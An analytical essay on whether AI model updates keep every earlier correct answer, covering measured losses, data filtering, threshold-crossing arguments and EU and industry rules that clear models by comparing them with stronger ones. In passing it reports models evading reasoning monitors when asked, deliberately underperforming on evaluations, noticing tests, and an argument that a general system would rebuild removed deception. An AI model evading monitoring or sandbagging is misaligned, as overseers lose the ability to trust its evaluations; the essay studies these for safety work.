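A developer who discovers losses could return to the old version, but would give up the new version's gains. In the UMBRELA tests, going from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 would lose correct grades amounting to 21.8% of the total, while the upgrade lost only 6.7%. The 15.1-point difference is the upgrade's net gain in accuracy, so going back always loses more than it recovers when the new version is more accurate overall. Going back helps when an update lowers accuracy. Returning from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-4o Mini, for example,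 would recover the 28.0% lost in the update and lose only about 7%.

It would be better to use the old version only for questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases by sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. They estimated the risk either from the new version's confidence in its answer or from how differently the two versions rated the same text. The table shows the percentage of losses that each method caught, and how the second method changed overall accuracy:

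| Update and test | Caught using confidence | Caught using differences between versions | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0 | 26.7 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 15.4 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 0.0 | 29.4 | +1.8 |

Sending random questions to the old version would catch about 10% of the losses. Both methods usually did better than that, but only the Gemma system became clearly more accurate. It recovered five of the 17 lost problems but had a net gain of only three, so it must have missed two that Gemma 2 had solved. Sheng and Lu chose the risk measures after seeing the results, so a developer should expect less from a measure chosen in advance.

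No single measure predicted losses best across all tasks and updates. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the best predictor, but mainly among questions the old version had got right. Low confidence also identifies questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those to the old version doesn't help. For programming problems with reliable tests, a developer doesn't need to predict losses and can instead run both versions and keep whichever program passes.

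### Falling scores in frontier releases

Public comparisons of the leading models mostly give total scores rather than answers to individual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes scores for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable:

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (overall) | 62.1 | 65.7 |
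| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.9% | 58.1% |

The overall index rose by 3.6 points, while three of the scores fell by 2.5 to 2.8. Falls of this size may be noise. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several figures in the announcement around launch. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run.

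Some of the score changes Forlini found were for models that had not changed. Fable 5.1's HealthBench score rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The published FrontierMath scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems, in which case the drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of only four problems. The HealthBench scores are also harder to interpret because OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5, which scored lower, when Fable 5.1 refused to respond.

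The announcement gives Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the same FrontierMath score of 87.8% (36 of 41 problems), but each model may have solved up to five problems that the other missed.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability evaluation for which it lists both models. But each figure is the model's highest score at any effort setting, so the two scores in a comparison may come from different settings. A user who switches models and keeps the same setting could still see a decline.

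Some developers also report setbacks in safety. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when it asked the models to evade monitoring. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Developers can check for particular setbacks before a release. OpenAI, for instance, retested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. Such checks cover only cases that testers have already recorded.

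## Arguments that a capable enough system will reach a given conclusion

Every kind of evidence discussed so far includes improved systems that lost correct conclusions. Some people still argue that all sufficiently capable AI systems will reach a certain conclusion. Whether such an argument holds depends on how much of the monotonicity assumption it relies on, and many rely on only a small part.

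### The argument in steps

Let c be the conclusion and θ the level of capability it requires. The argument is then:

1. c needs a capability of at least θ, and some system above θ reaches it.
2. Capability keeps rising, since each new system improves on the last.
3. An improved system can still reach every conclusion that its predecessor could.
4. So from some point on, every system reaches c.

The first two premises guarantee only that one system in the series reaches c. Premise 3, the monotonicity assumption, extends this to every later system.

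A writer can avoid stating premise 3 by defining θ as a level above which *every* system reaches c. The argument is then valid without premise 3, but only because the definition contains the assumption. Finding one system above θ that reaches c would no longer be enough to support premise 1. The definition also treats capability as a single quantity, although a model can improve overall while the skill it uses to reach c declines. For instance, reasoning training made one Llama model much better at mathematics and much worse at questions about sports and films.

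Several weaker premises could replace premise 3:

| Replacement for premise 3 | What follows | A claim this would support |
|---|---|---|
| No system loses c itself | Every later system reaches c | Developers cannot build a more capable system that lacks c |
| Most later systems reach c | Any given later system probably reaches c | Developers should prepare for c in the next release |
| At any time, some existing system reaches c | Anyone who can use all the systems can get c | Keeping c out of one system does not keep it from the public |
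| Nothing | At least one system reaches c at some time | A single system that reaches c could do lasting harm |

The first replacement gives the same result as the original but assumes much less, because it concerns only c rather than all conclusions. It still requires evidence about c in particular. A high average retention rate would not be enough, since c could be an exception.

### A model in which conclusions come and go

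A simple model shows how far "usually" can be from "always". Suppose each update removes c with probability 0.01 if the system has it, and restores it with probability 0.05 if the system lacks it. If p is the probability that the current version has c, the probability for the next version is

0.99p + 0.05(1 − p).

In the long run, this probability approaches the solution of 0.01p = 0.05(1 − p), which is p = 0.05/0.06, or about 83%. More generally, if an update removes c with probability a and restores it with probability b, the long-run share of versions with c is b/(a + b).

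On average, a system keeps conclusion c for 100 updates before losing it and regains it 20 updates later. The chance of keeping c through 100 updates in a row is 37%, and over an unlimited series of updates a loss is certain. In this model, most later systems reach c, but there is no point after which every system does.

The difference matters more when a plan needs several conclusions. If it needs ten and each comes and goes independently, only 16% of versions will have all ten. Having several developers, by contrast, makes it more likely that some current model has c. If three developers have independent series of models, at least one of the three current models will have c 99.5% of the time.

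The rates are illustrative, and measured loss rates for real updates vary too widely to supply a standard value. Among other simplifications, the model keeps the loss rate constant, although a conclusion that has only just come within reach is probably easier to lose than one the system reaches easily. If the loss rate instead starts at 1% and halves with every update, the chance of ever losing c is less than 2%.

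If the loss rate falls more slowly, to 1/2% at the second update, 1/3% at the third and so on, c will eventually disappear, but the chance of losing it within a thousand updates is only about 7%. In general, if the loss rates have a finite sum and the chance of regaining c stays at 5%, c will be present in every version from some point on. A defender of the original argument could therefore replace premise 3 with the claim that losses of c become rare fast enough.

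The model also treats updates as independent. But a developer who notices a loss may repair it in the next version, which raises b, while one who removed c on purpose will try to keep it out, which brings b close to zero. Different companies' language models may also lose c together, because the companies use similar data and methods. The model also treats c as either present or absent, whereas a language model has some probability of reaching it on each attempt.

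### Strategies that earlier systems could not find

A 2023 forum post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, contains an argument of this type. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The author argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and predicts that a system that acquires it "will implement strategies it never thought of before."

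The author compares general intelligence to Turing completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any possible computation, given enough time and memory. A set that falls just short cannot do this, so at least one important ability is all-or-nothing. The author describes general intelligence as a planning method that can immediately use any new concept the system forms. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could read the rules and see that the centre is a good square before playing a practice game.

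This account answers the evidence about losses, because a general system could work out again whatever it had lost. The author argues, for example, that developers could disable deception in a less general system by removing the parts responsible, but that a general one would build replacements. In the model above, b would be close to one. With b at 0.9 and a still at 0.01, c would be present in 99% of versions.

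However, Turing completeness concerns what a system can do with unlimited time and memory. One Turing-complete computer may take a second over a calculation that takes another a century. The author accepts that people have such limits and calls them quantitative. But D(S) is defined for a fixed budget, so a system that could rebuild c in principle may not manage it in the time it has.

The author also concedes that a newly general system may be weak, because its general reasoning may have little computing power and older habits may override it. A footnote describes a hypothetical general system with a second system on top that only deletes the first one's module for writing perfect Python code. The combination would be less general than the first system alone. If a developer added the second system in an update, the ability to write perfect Python code would disappear, but the method of general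 reasoning would stay intact.

In an exchange below the post, one critic argues that computers passed any such threshold decades ago, since even very simple machines are Turing-complete. Researchers have since combined general computation with planning in many ways, but in the critic's view this brought much smaller gains than the gradual accumulation of better concepts and methods. The critic likewise attributes the gap between humans and other animals to language and culture, which let people build on one another's discoveries.

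The author replies that if people lacked true generality, they should find parts of the world impossible to understand. For example, they might watch octopuses carry out successful plans that no human could follow. The critic answers that much of the world was incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand it through generations of accumulated work.

Their disagreement affects how easily a system could recover from a loss. If the system's abilities consist mainly of accumulated knowledge, an update can remove one item and leave the rest, and the system may need new data or experience to get that item back. If its abilities come mainly from one general method, it can work out the lost item again by reasoning.

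The post's main warning does not depend on who is right about this. The warning is that safeguards developed on earlier systems may fail on the first fully general one, and a single system that finds a harmful strategy would be enough. The author also claims that developers cannot remove a general system's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to do advanced engineering, because the two are in some sense the same capability. This claim covers every general system, so it requires much more than the warning does, namely the first replacement in the table. Experiments in which models lose some abilities and gain others are only slight evidence against it, because accidental losses don't show that developers could remove a chosen ability and keep it out.

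### Facts that a model can infer from what remains

The second argument concerns removing hazardous information from training data so that a model never learns it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) states the conclusion, "Data filtering therefore delays a capability". Some supporters of filtering agree that it may only cause a delay. A forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training* argues that models could then use the missing capabilities only if they acquired the information elsewhere or were "strong enough to invent them on their own". The post's author expects both to take long enough to help safety research.

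The strongest version of the argument concerns a fact that has been filtered out of the training data but follows from public facts. Ordinary science also depends on those public facts, so developers can't remove them without making the model much less useful. By the weakening rule, adding more training data can't stop the filtered fact from following. A good enough reasoner will therefore find it, and the filter only delays the discovery.

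Models can make some inferences of this kind. In an experiment described in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the city. When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both.

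The models were much less reliable with more complicated patterns, and in 2024 the researchers judged that current models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later evidence of the same ability, such as models that could describe behaviour they had learned only from examples.

A model can also learn all the premises and still fail to reach the conclusion. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about invented people. A model might correctly name someone's closest friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's date of birth, yet fail when a single question asked for the date of birth of the person's closest friend. This happened even when the models answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly. Practice at combining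 facts about some people helped the models answer new questions about those people, but never about people who had not appeared in such exercises. The test did not let models write out their reasoning. Writing down the friend's name first should make the second step much easier.

The argument also assumes that the public facts are enough to determine the answer. Often they are compatible with several answers, and only an experiment can show which is right. A better reasoner would then see that the evidence was insufficient, and so would be *less* likely to endorse the right answer on a guess.

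Researchers could test this assumption on harmless discoveries. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known result from a model, along with any material that would reveal it, and then asking the model to derive it again from permitted premises. A proof checker or hidden program tests would check the attempt. Researchers could also train a model only on old text. The programmer Simon Willison describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, whose developers want to know whether such models can invent things that came later. They cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with knowledge only up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

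### How long filtering delays a skill

Marosi and Antal measured the delay in chess, where a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must respond at once. They trained models to predict moves but withheld some or all of the training signal for replies to check. Models that received 10% of this signal reached the same skill at these replies later than fully trained models, after more progress on the rest of the game. The delay hardly changed between models with 10 million and 3 billion weights.

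Models can also learn part of the skill from other positions. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurred. When first given a position with a check, these models ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. But the models trained without checks were worse at telling legal moves from illegal ones. In a test that paired two positions so that one move was legal only in the first and another only in the second, the largest of these models preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of cases, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models.

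Other skills didn't emerge from the rest of the data at all. In text that describes molecules, certain digits mark where a ring of atoms closes. A model that never received a training signal for these digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with the signal restored, that probability rose to 0.36.

The results therefore best support the "only delays" claim when some of the data gets through the filter or becomes available later. Chess models that had received none of the signal were still below the researchers' target level when the signal returned. These models had also fallen further behind fully trained models as both improved. The researchers estimate that their odds of choosing a legal reply fell from about 13% of a fully trained model's odds to about 1.4%.

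General progress did, however, reduce the data needed to learn the missing skill. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3–8% including a warm-up phase. To check whether the models had simply become faster learners, the researchers also taught them an equally difficult rule with scrambled moves, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule.

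After training on how to answer checks from knights, which can never be blocked, a small chess model became slightly worse at positions where blocking was the only legal reply. This fits the view that abilities accumulate separately, though a small chess model is weak evidence about the hypothetical general system in the "Least Forgiving" post.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model did. When they filtered whole documents instead, the gap was only about 30-fold. If developers quadrupled their computation each year, they would close a fixed 7,000-fold gap in about six years.

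But the gap grew with the size of the model. Suppose prediction error falls as a power of the computation used, and filtering halves the exponent. If an unfiltered model needs 1,000 times the computation of a small starting model to learn a skill, a filtered model would need a million times the computation of that starting model. The filter would still "only delay" the skill, but the delay could be longer than anyone needs to plan for.

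Developers can extend the delay further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to predict such text *worse*. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning a model with 1 billion weights then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise making it less capable. A model can therefore become more capable and still be unable to reach a chosen conclusion, at least for a time.

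Filtering is less effective against people who already have the information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text, but could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of the original training data. In their test, they restored a programming language to a 7-billion-weight model using up to 13% of its training tokens. The share of its programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, close to the unfiltered model's 41%.

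Extra data can also make a model lose a correct answer, even though under the weakening rule it can't remove a derivation. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares a model trained on a full set of texts with one trained without the texts that supported certain facts. The second model did better on some questions. For example, it could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" was removed as a competing answer, where the full model had failed. The strongest form of the argument relies on what the public facts imply, which isn't enough to predict the answer a model trained on them will give.

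This hardly matters for a warning about misuse. The warning holds if one available system can infer the hidden fact, or if a user can fine-tune one until it can, even if some later systems cannot. The usefulness of filtering depends much more on the length of the delay than on monotonicity.

### Rare conclusions, old models and second opinions

A defender of premise 3 could reply that systems mostly lose conclusions they had rarely reached. That is largely true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where many of the lost solutions had appeared only a few times in hundreds of attempts. But fine-tuning and new releases also removed answers that models had given reliably.

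The reply is also least helpful just after a system crosses the threshold θ, because the system will then likely reach c only occasionally. The reply becomes more plausible as capability rises well past θ, but even then it supports only the claim that the system usually reaches c, not that it always does.

Another reply is that a new model does not destroy the old one. Let S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ be all the systems that exist. The set of conclusions that at least one of them can reach is

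D(S₁) ∪ D(S₂) ∪ … ∪ D(Sₙ).

Adding a system never shrinks this set, so it grows monotonically as long as people keep the old systems and give each its original budget. The systems may reach more when used together, since one can supply a step that another needs. The set can shrink if a company withdraws a model and no one else has a copy. Models with public weights are much harder to withdraw, because anyone may have downloaded them.

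This reply is a good defense of the misuse argument, since a determined user can try one system after another. But it doesn't support a prediction about what the newest system will conclude on its own. If that system fails to notice that it is being tested, it doesn't matter that an older one would have noticed.

The newest system could, however, consult its predecessor, as in the attempts to send risky questions to an old model. It would then need a way to choose between the two answers. In the earlier example with a hundred problems, the new model lost six correct answers and gained 16, so exactly one of the two models was right on 22 problems. Always using the new model's answer gives the right result on 16 of the 22, or 73%. Consulting the old model raises the score only if the system picks the right answer on more than 16 of the 22.

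Suppose it picks correctly 90% of the time, whichever model is right. Its score rises from 80 to about 84. On average it recovers five or six lost answers but gives up one or two of the gains, so even a useful adviser doesn't guarantee that c survives. The exception is a conclusion that the system can check, such as a proof or a factor of a large number, because it can then safely accept the right answer from either model.

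### When a better reasoner rejects the argument

The argument's conclusion is that every later system "reaches" c, but predictions about behaviour usually depend on the system also endorsing c. A better reasoner may be able to reproduce the argument for c that convinced its predecessor and also see what is wrong with it.

Suppose that half of a system's conversations are tests. An odd-sounding company name appears in 80% of the tests and 60% of the real conversations. A weak reasoner treats such a name as proof of a test. A better one calculates the probability as

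(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%,

and draws no conclusion. When the conversation really is a test, the weak reasoner is right and the better one has lost a correct conclusion by reasoning well. With more evidence it might reach the conclusion again, this time for good reasons.

A defender of a threshold-crossing argument should therefore show that later systems could find a sound argument for c. Evidence that an earlier system believed c is not enough. If the only available arguments for c are bad, a more capable system is less likely to endorse c, even if c is true.

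The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has tried to define what it would mean for one reasoner's beliefs to "dominate" another's. This can be read as an attempt to say what full monotonicity would require of beliefs rather than proofs. Christiano rejects an obvious definition, that the better-informed reasoner should be closer to the truth on every question. He considers it unachievable because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse.

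For example, suppose a fair die has landed on 4, out of sight. Someone who knows nothing else gives a 50% probability to an even number. Someone who learns, correctly, that the number isn't 2 gives it only 40%, since two of the five remaining numbers are even. The second person knows more, but their estimate is further from the truth.

Christiano instead defines dominance from the point of view of a third reasoner, whom we can call the judge. Let A(X) and B(X) be two reasoners' estimates of some quantity X, and let J be the judge's expectation. A dominates B in the judge's view if

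J(X | Φ) = J(A(X) | Φ)

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about A's and B's beliefs. In other words, whatever the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs, the judge still expects A's estimates to be right on average. If A says 40% and B says 50%, the judge says 40%.

In the die example, a judge who knows how each person got their information would say that the better-informed person dominates the other. The judge also expects that person to do better on average. We can score each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, counting an even number as 1 and an odd one as 0. Once we know the number isn't 2, the expected error is 0.24 for an estimate of 40% and 0.25 for an estimate of 50%.

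Dominance is still very demanding. Suppose someone found B by searching for any program that predicted well. Perhaps nobody understands why it works, but its record gives the judge a reason to trust it. A must then make use of whatever B has discovered, or the judge will sometimes prefer B. No fixed system can do this for every possible B, because B can be arbitrarily sophisticated. Christiano therefore compares each B with a version of A that has somewhat more computing power and, in the practical case, can use B as a hint.

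Real model updates can fail to meet this standard. With one of the prompts for grading search results, Qwen3 agreed with human graders far less often than Qwen2.5 did. A judge who knew this would often side with Qwen2.5, so Qwen3 does not dominate Qwen2.5.

Yet even if each system in a series dominated the one before, a later system could give up c after an earlier one had reached it. The later system could learn something true but misleading, as the person who learned that the die had not landed on 2 became less confident that the number was even.

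## Safety rules that clear a model by comparing it with a stronger one

Threshold-crossing arguments use the monotonicity assumption to predict what stronger systems will be able to do. Some safety rules use it in reverse, to infer what weaker systems cannot do. If S′ improves on S, the reverse form is

if c is not in D(S′), then c is not in D(S).

This is logically equivalent to D(S) ⊆ D(S′), so every loss is a counterexample to both. In the earlier example with a hundred problems, the new model scored higher, but the old one solved six that the new one missed. A tester who examined only the new model would wrongly conclude that the old one could not solve those six.

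For safety, the worry is that one of the six is something dangerous. Suppose a developer has shown that one model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, and now wants to release another model that scores no higher on benchmarks. The developer might reason as follows:

1. The reference model cannot do h, the hazardous task.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks.
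3. So the new model is no more capable than the reference model.
4. So the new model cannot do h either.

Step 3 treats benchmark scores as a measure of capability, and step 4 uses the reverse form of the monotonicity assumption. That assumption only compares a system with improved versions of itself, but a comparison rule may apply to two models with different designs and training data, neither of which is a version of the other. The argument therefore needs a further assumption to cover such models.

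### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that all these developers must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

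For any one of these risks, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error; and
- the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

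Either the reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or the developer must have completed a full risk assessment of it, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The developer must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, which in practice rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

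With the new status, the developer need not have independent evaluators test the model before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model has the status for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for the developer's most capable models. But it must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the AI Office. The Code therefore relies on the reverse form to decide how much outside scrutiny a model gets.

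The third condition limits that reliance the most. A small model trained on virology papers might score below the reference on general tests and still be more dangerous, and its developer would have to take that training into account. A weaker model can also be more likely to help with harmful requests. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has proposed combining measures of capability with safety benchmarks for a more complete assessment.

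The benchmark condition lets developers disregard minor increases over the reference score if these do not materially raise the risk. A model that passes the comparison can apparently become the reference for the next one, so small increases could add up. If each of five successive models scores one point above its reference, the fifth is five points above the original. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but they leave its size to the developer. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can also serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the developer has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. In that case, the first premise of the argument may rest on very little testing.

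If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. During that time, models that relied on the comparison can stay on the market.

A separate exemption uses the reverse form more directly. The Code does not require developers to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing new. This reasoning is sound if "inferior" means that the public model can do every harmful thing the exempt model can. If it only means a lower overall score, the thief might gain a harmful capability that the public model lacks.

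The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as guidance that adds no obligations beyond the Act's. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

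The AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with technical discussions, but it can demand access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover, or request the model's withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

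### Relative capability assessments

Developers were already comparing models in this way before the Code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body on its members' emerging practices, calls the method a "relative capability assessment". A developer can clear a model by showing that it is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, for example because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. The developer can also show that the model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, and then apply similar safeguards.

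Comparisons with unprotected and protected models both depend on the reverse form. The comparison with a protected model also needs evidence that the safeguards will work as well on the new model, which a comparison of capabilities cannot provide.

The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can estimate a model's abilities in dangerous fields without testing all of them. Because a correlation can have exceptions, the Forum also asks experts to look for models that perform similarly on general tests but have improved in a narrow field relevant to the risk. If a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, it may need a separate assessment even if its benchmark scores are lower.

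Developers can also conclude less from a comparison when the model is close to a dangerous level of capability. Far below that level, a modest increase over an earlier model may not require deeper testing, because even a large measurement error would not put the model near it. The Forum warns that closer to that level, a small rise in a score could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability. It suggests that developers select too many models for further testing rather than too few, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

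The Forum also notes that developers seldom check thoroughly whether a benchmark measures what it should, that they run the same benchmark in different ways, and that a low score may mean a model refused to answer or deliberately did badly. Comparisons between companies are especially difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

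### A sample policy for models behind the frontier

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has written a sample policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer may consider a model safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set level on every one of several general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
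- It scores below separate levels on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must start more intensive evaluations and adopt safeguards to match the results.

METR lets each developer set the levels, but asks for general scores "conservatively below" the best of early 2024 and hazard scores "significantly below" those of leading models and human experts. For example, on one set of questions about laboratory protocols, it gives reference scores of 79% for a human expert, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

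A low cap on a model's score gives better protection than a required gap between its score and a reference model's, because the cap also limits how many problems the model can solve that the reference missed. If the model solves only 5 out of 100 hazard-related problems, at most 5 can be ones the reference missed. If the model solves 60 and the reference solves 75, the model could have solved all 25 that the reference missed, even though it scored 15 points lower.

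The sample policy also lets one evaluation cover later models. After a model exceeds the levels, the developer must repeat the intensive evaluation every six months and for any model trained with at least four times as much "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) as the last one evaluated. This approach depends on capability not jumping too far between evaluations. To support that assumption, the developer must forecast how much further training would be safe, and a third party must approve the forecast. This differs from the reverse form because the later model is probably more capable than the one evaluated.

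Company policies have used similar intervals. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since revised, reserved its comprehensive assessment for models "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers may set a performance increase or a length of time that triggers fuller testing, and that relative assessments can usually clear models behind the frontier. Companies differ in how much they rely on scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out the policies of xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. METR (2025) has also published a template for companies that follow the EU Code, with a section for "similarly safe or safer" models.

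### What a single capability scale presupposes

These rules work perfectly only if we can rank models so that each one solves everything the models below it solve. Suppose model A solves tasks 1 and 2, and model B solves tasks 1, 2 and 3. These sets are nested, so we can identify exactly which tasks each model solves from one number per model. Now add model C, which solves tasks 1 and 4. However we order the tasks by difficulty, at least one model solves a harder task and misses an easier one. C does if task 4 is harder than task 2, and B does if task 4 is easier.

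Models and tasks fit into one order without exceptions only if, for any two models, one solves every task the other solves. Claiming that a capability scale fits perfectly therefore means assuming that solved sets are monotonic.

Practical scales use probabilities, which allow some exceptions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a "discrimination" a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

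P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. As long as a is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to succeed on every question. A weaker model can still, by luck, answer a question correctly when a stronger one fails. Suppose a is 1 and the stronger model's ability is one unit higher. On a question that the stronger model gets right half the time, the weaker one succeeds 27% of the time. If each model makes one attempt, the weaker one succeeds and the stronger one fails 13% of the time. This chance is at most about 14% at any difficulty, and at most about 1.4% when the gap is four units.

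The pass@k studies strictly test this theory. If a trained model were more likely than its base model to solve each problem, its pass@k would also be higher for every k. But in the training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The trained model must have become less likely to solve some problems, so no single ability with positive discriminations can describe both models.

A question with negative discrimination is one on which better test-takers do worse. Exam designers usually treat such questions as faulty and remove them. This is sensible for an exam, but a safety tester who did the same would remove the tasks on which a weaker model was more dangerous.

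### How well two capability scales fit

The Epoch Capabilities Index, by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale with the same kind of curve. It fits a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, to the models' overall benchmark scores. Because those scores are averages over whole benchmarks, the index cannot show which problems a weaker model solved and a stronger one missed.

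Even total scores do not fit one scale exactly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the main pattern in benchmark scores was that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. The next largest pattern separated models better at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, from models better at mathematics and vision. Epoch called this second pattern "Claudiness", after the Claude models, which were strongest at agentic tasks. A general index is useful evidence that one model is broadly weaker than another, but if a risk depends mostly on agentic skill, the models should be compared on that skill.

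METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of this time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, the logarithm of task length explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates. This is a close fit for a single measure, but there could still be short tasks that models usually fail and long ones that they usually solve.

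The curves can also have different slopes, so the ranking may depend on the success rate a tester chooses. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 1. Model B has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, and each doubling lowers its log-odds by 0.5. A's 80% horizon is then 23 minutes, while B's is only 13. A developer who cleared A because B had the longer 50% horizon would miss that A is more reliable on short tasks.

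### A task that only the base model solves

Suppose a developer has a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model scores higher on every benchmark when each model gets one attempt per question. Testers give the trained model 256 attempts at a hazardous task, and it fails them all. The developer concludes that the trained model cannot do the task, clears the base model because it is weaker, and publishes the weights of both.

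If training has cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, as in the earlier example of a rare solution, this test would probably mislead the developer. The trained model would probably fail all 256 attempts, while the base model would very likely succeed at least once. From 256 failures, the developer can conclude only that the trained model's rate is probably below about 1.2%, so it could still be as high as the base model's 1%.

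Ordinary benchmark comparisons would not reveal the problem. Some of the reference scores in METR's sample policy are based on the most common of 32 answers, so a solution that a model finds once in a hundred attempts would almost never be the answer scored.

Removing the safeguards may not reveal it either. Samwald and colleagues require developers to give external evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, unless the model has "similarly safe or safer" status. That version may have gone through the same reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming and lost the same rare solutions.

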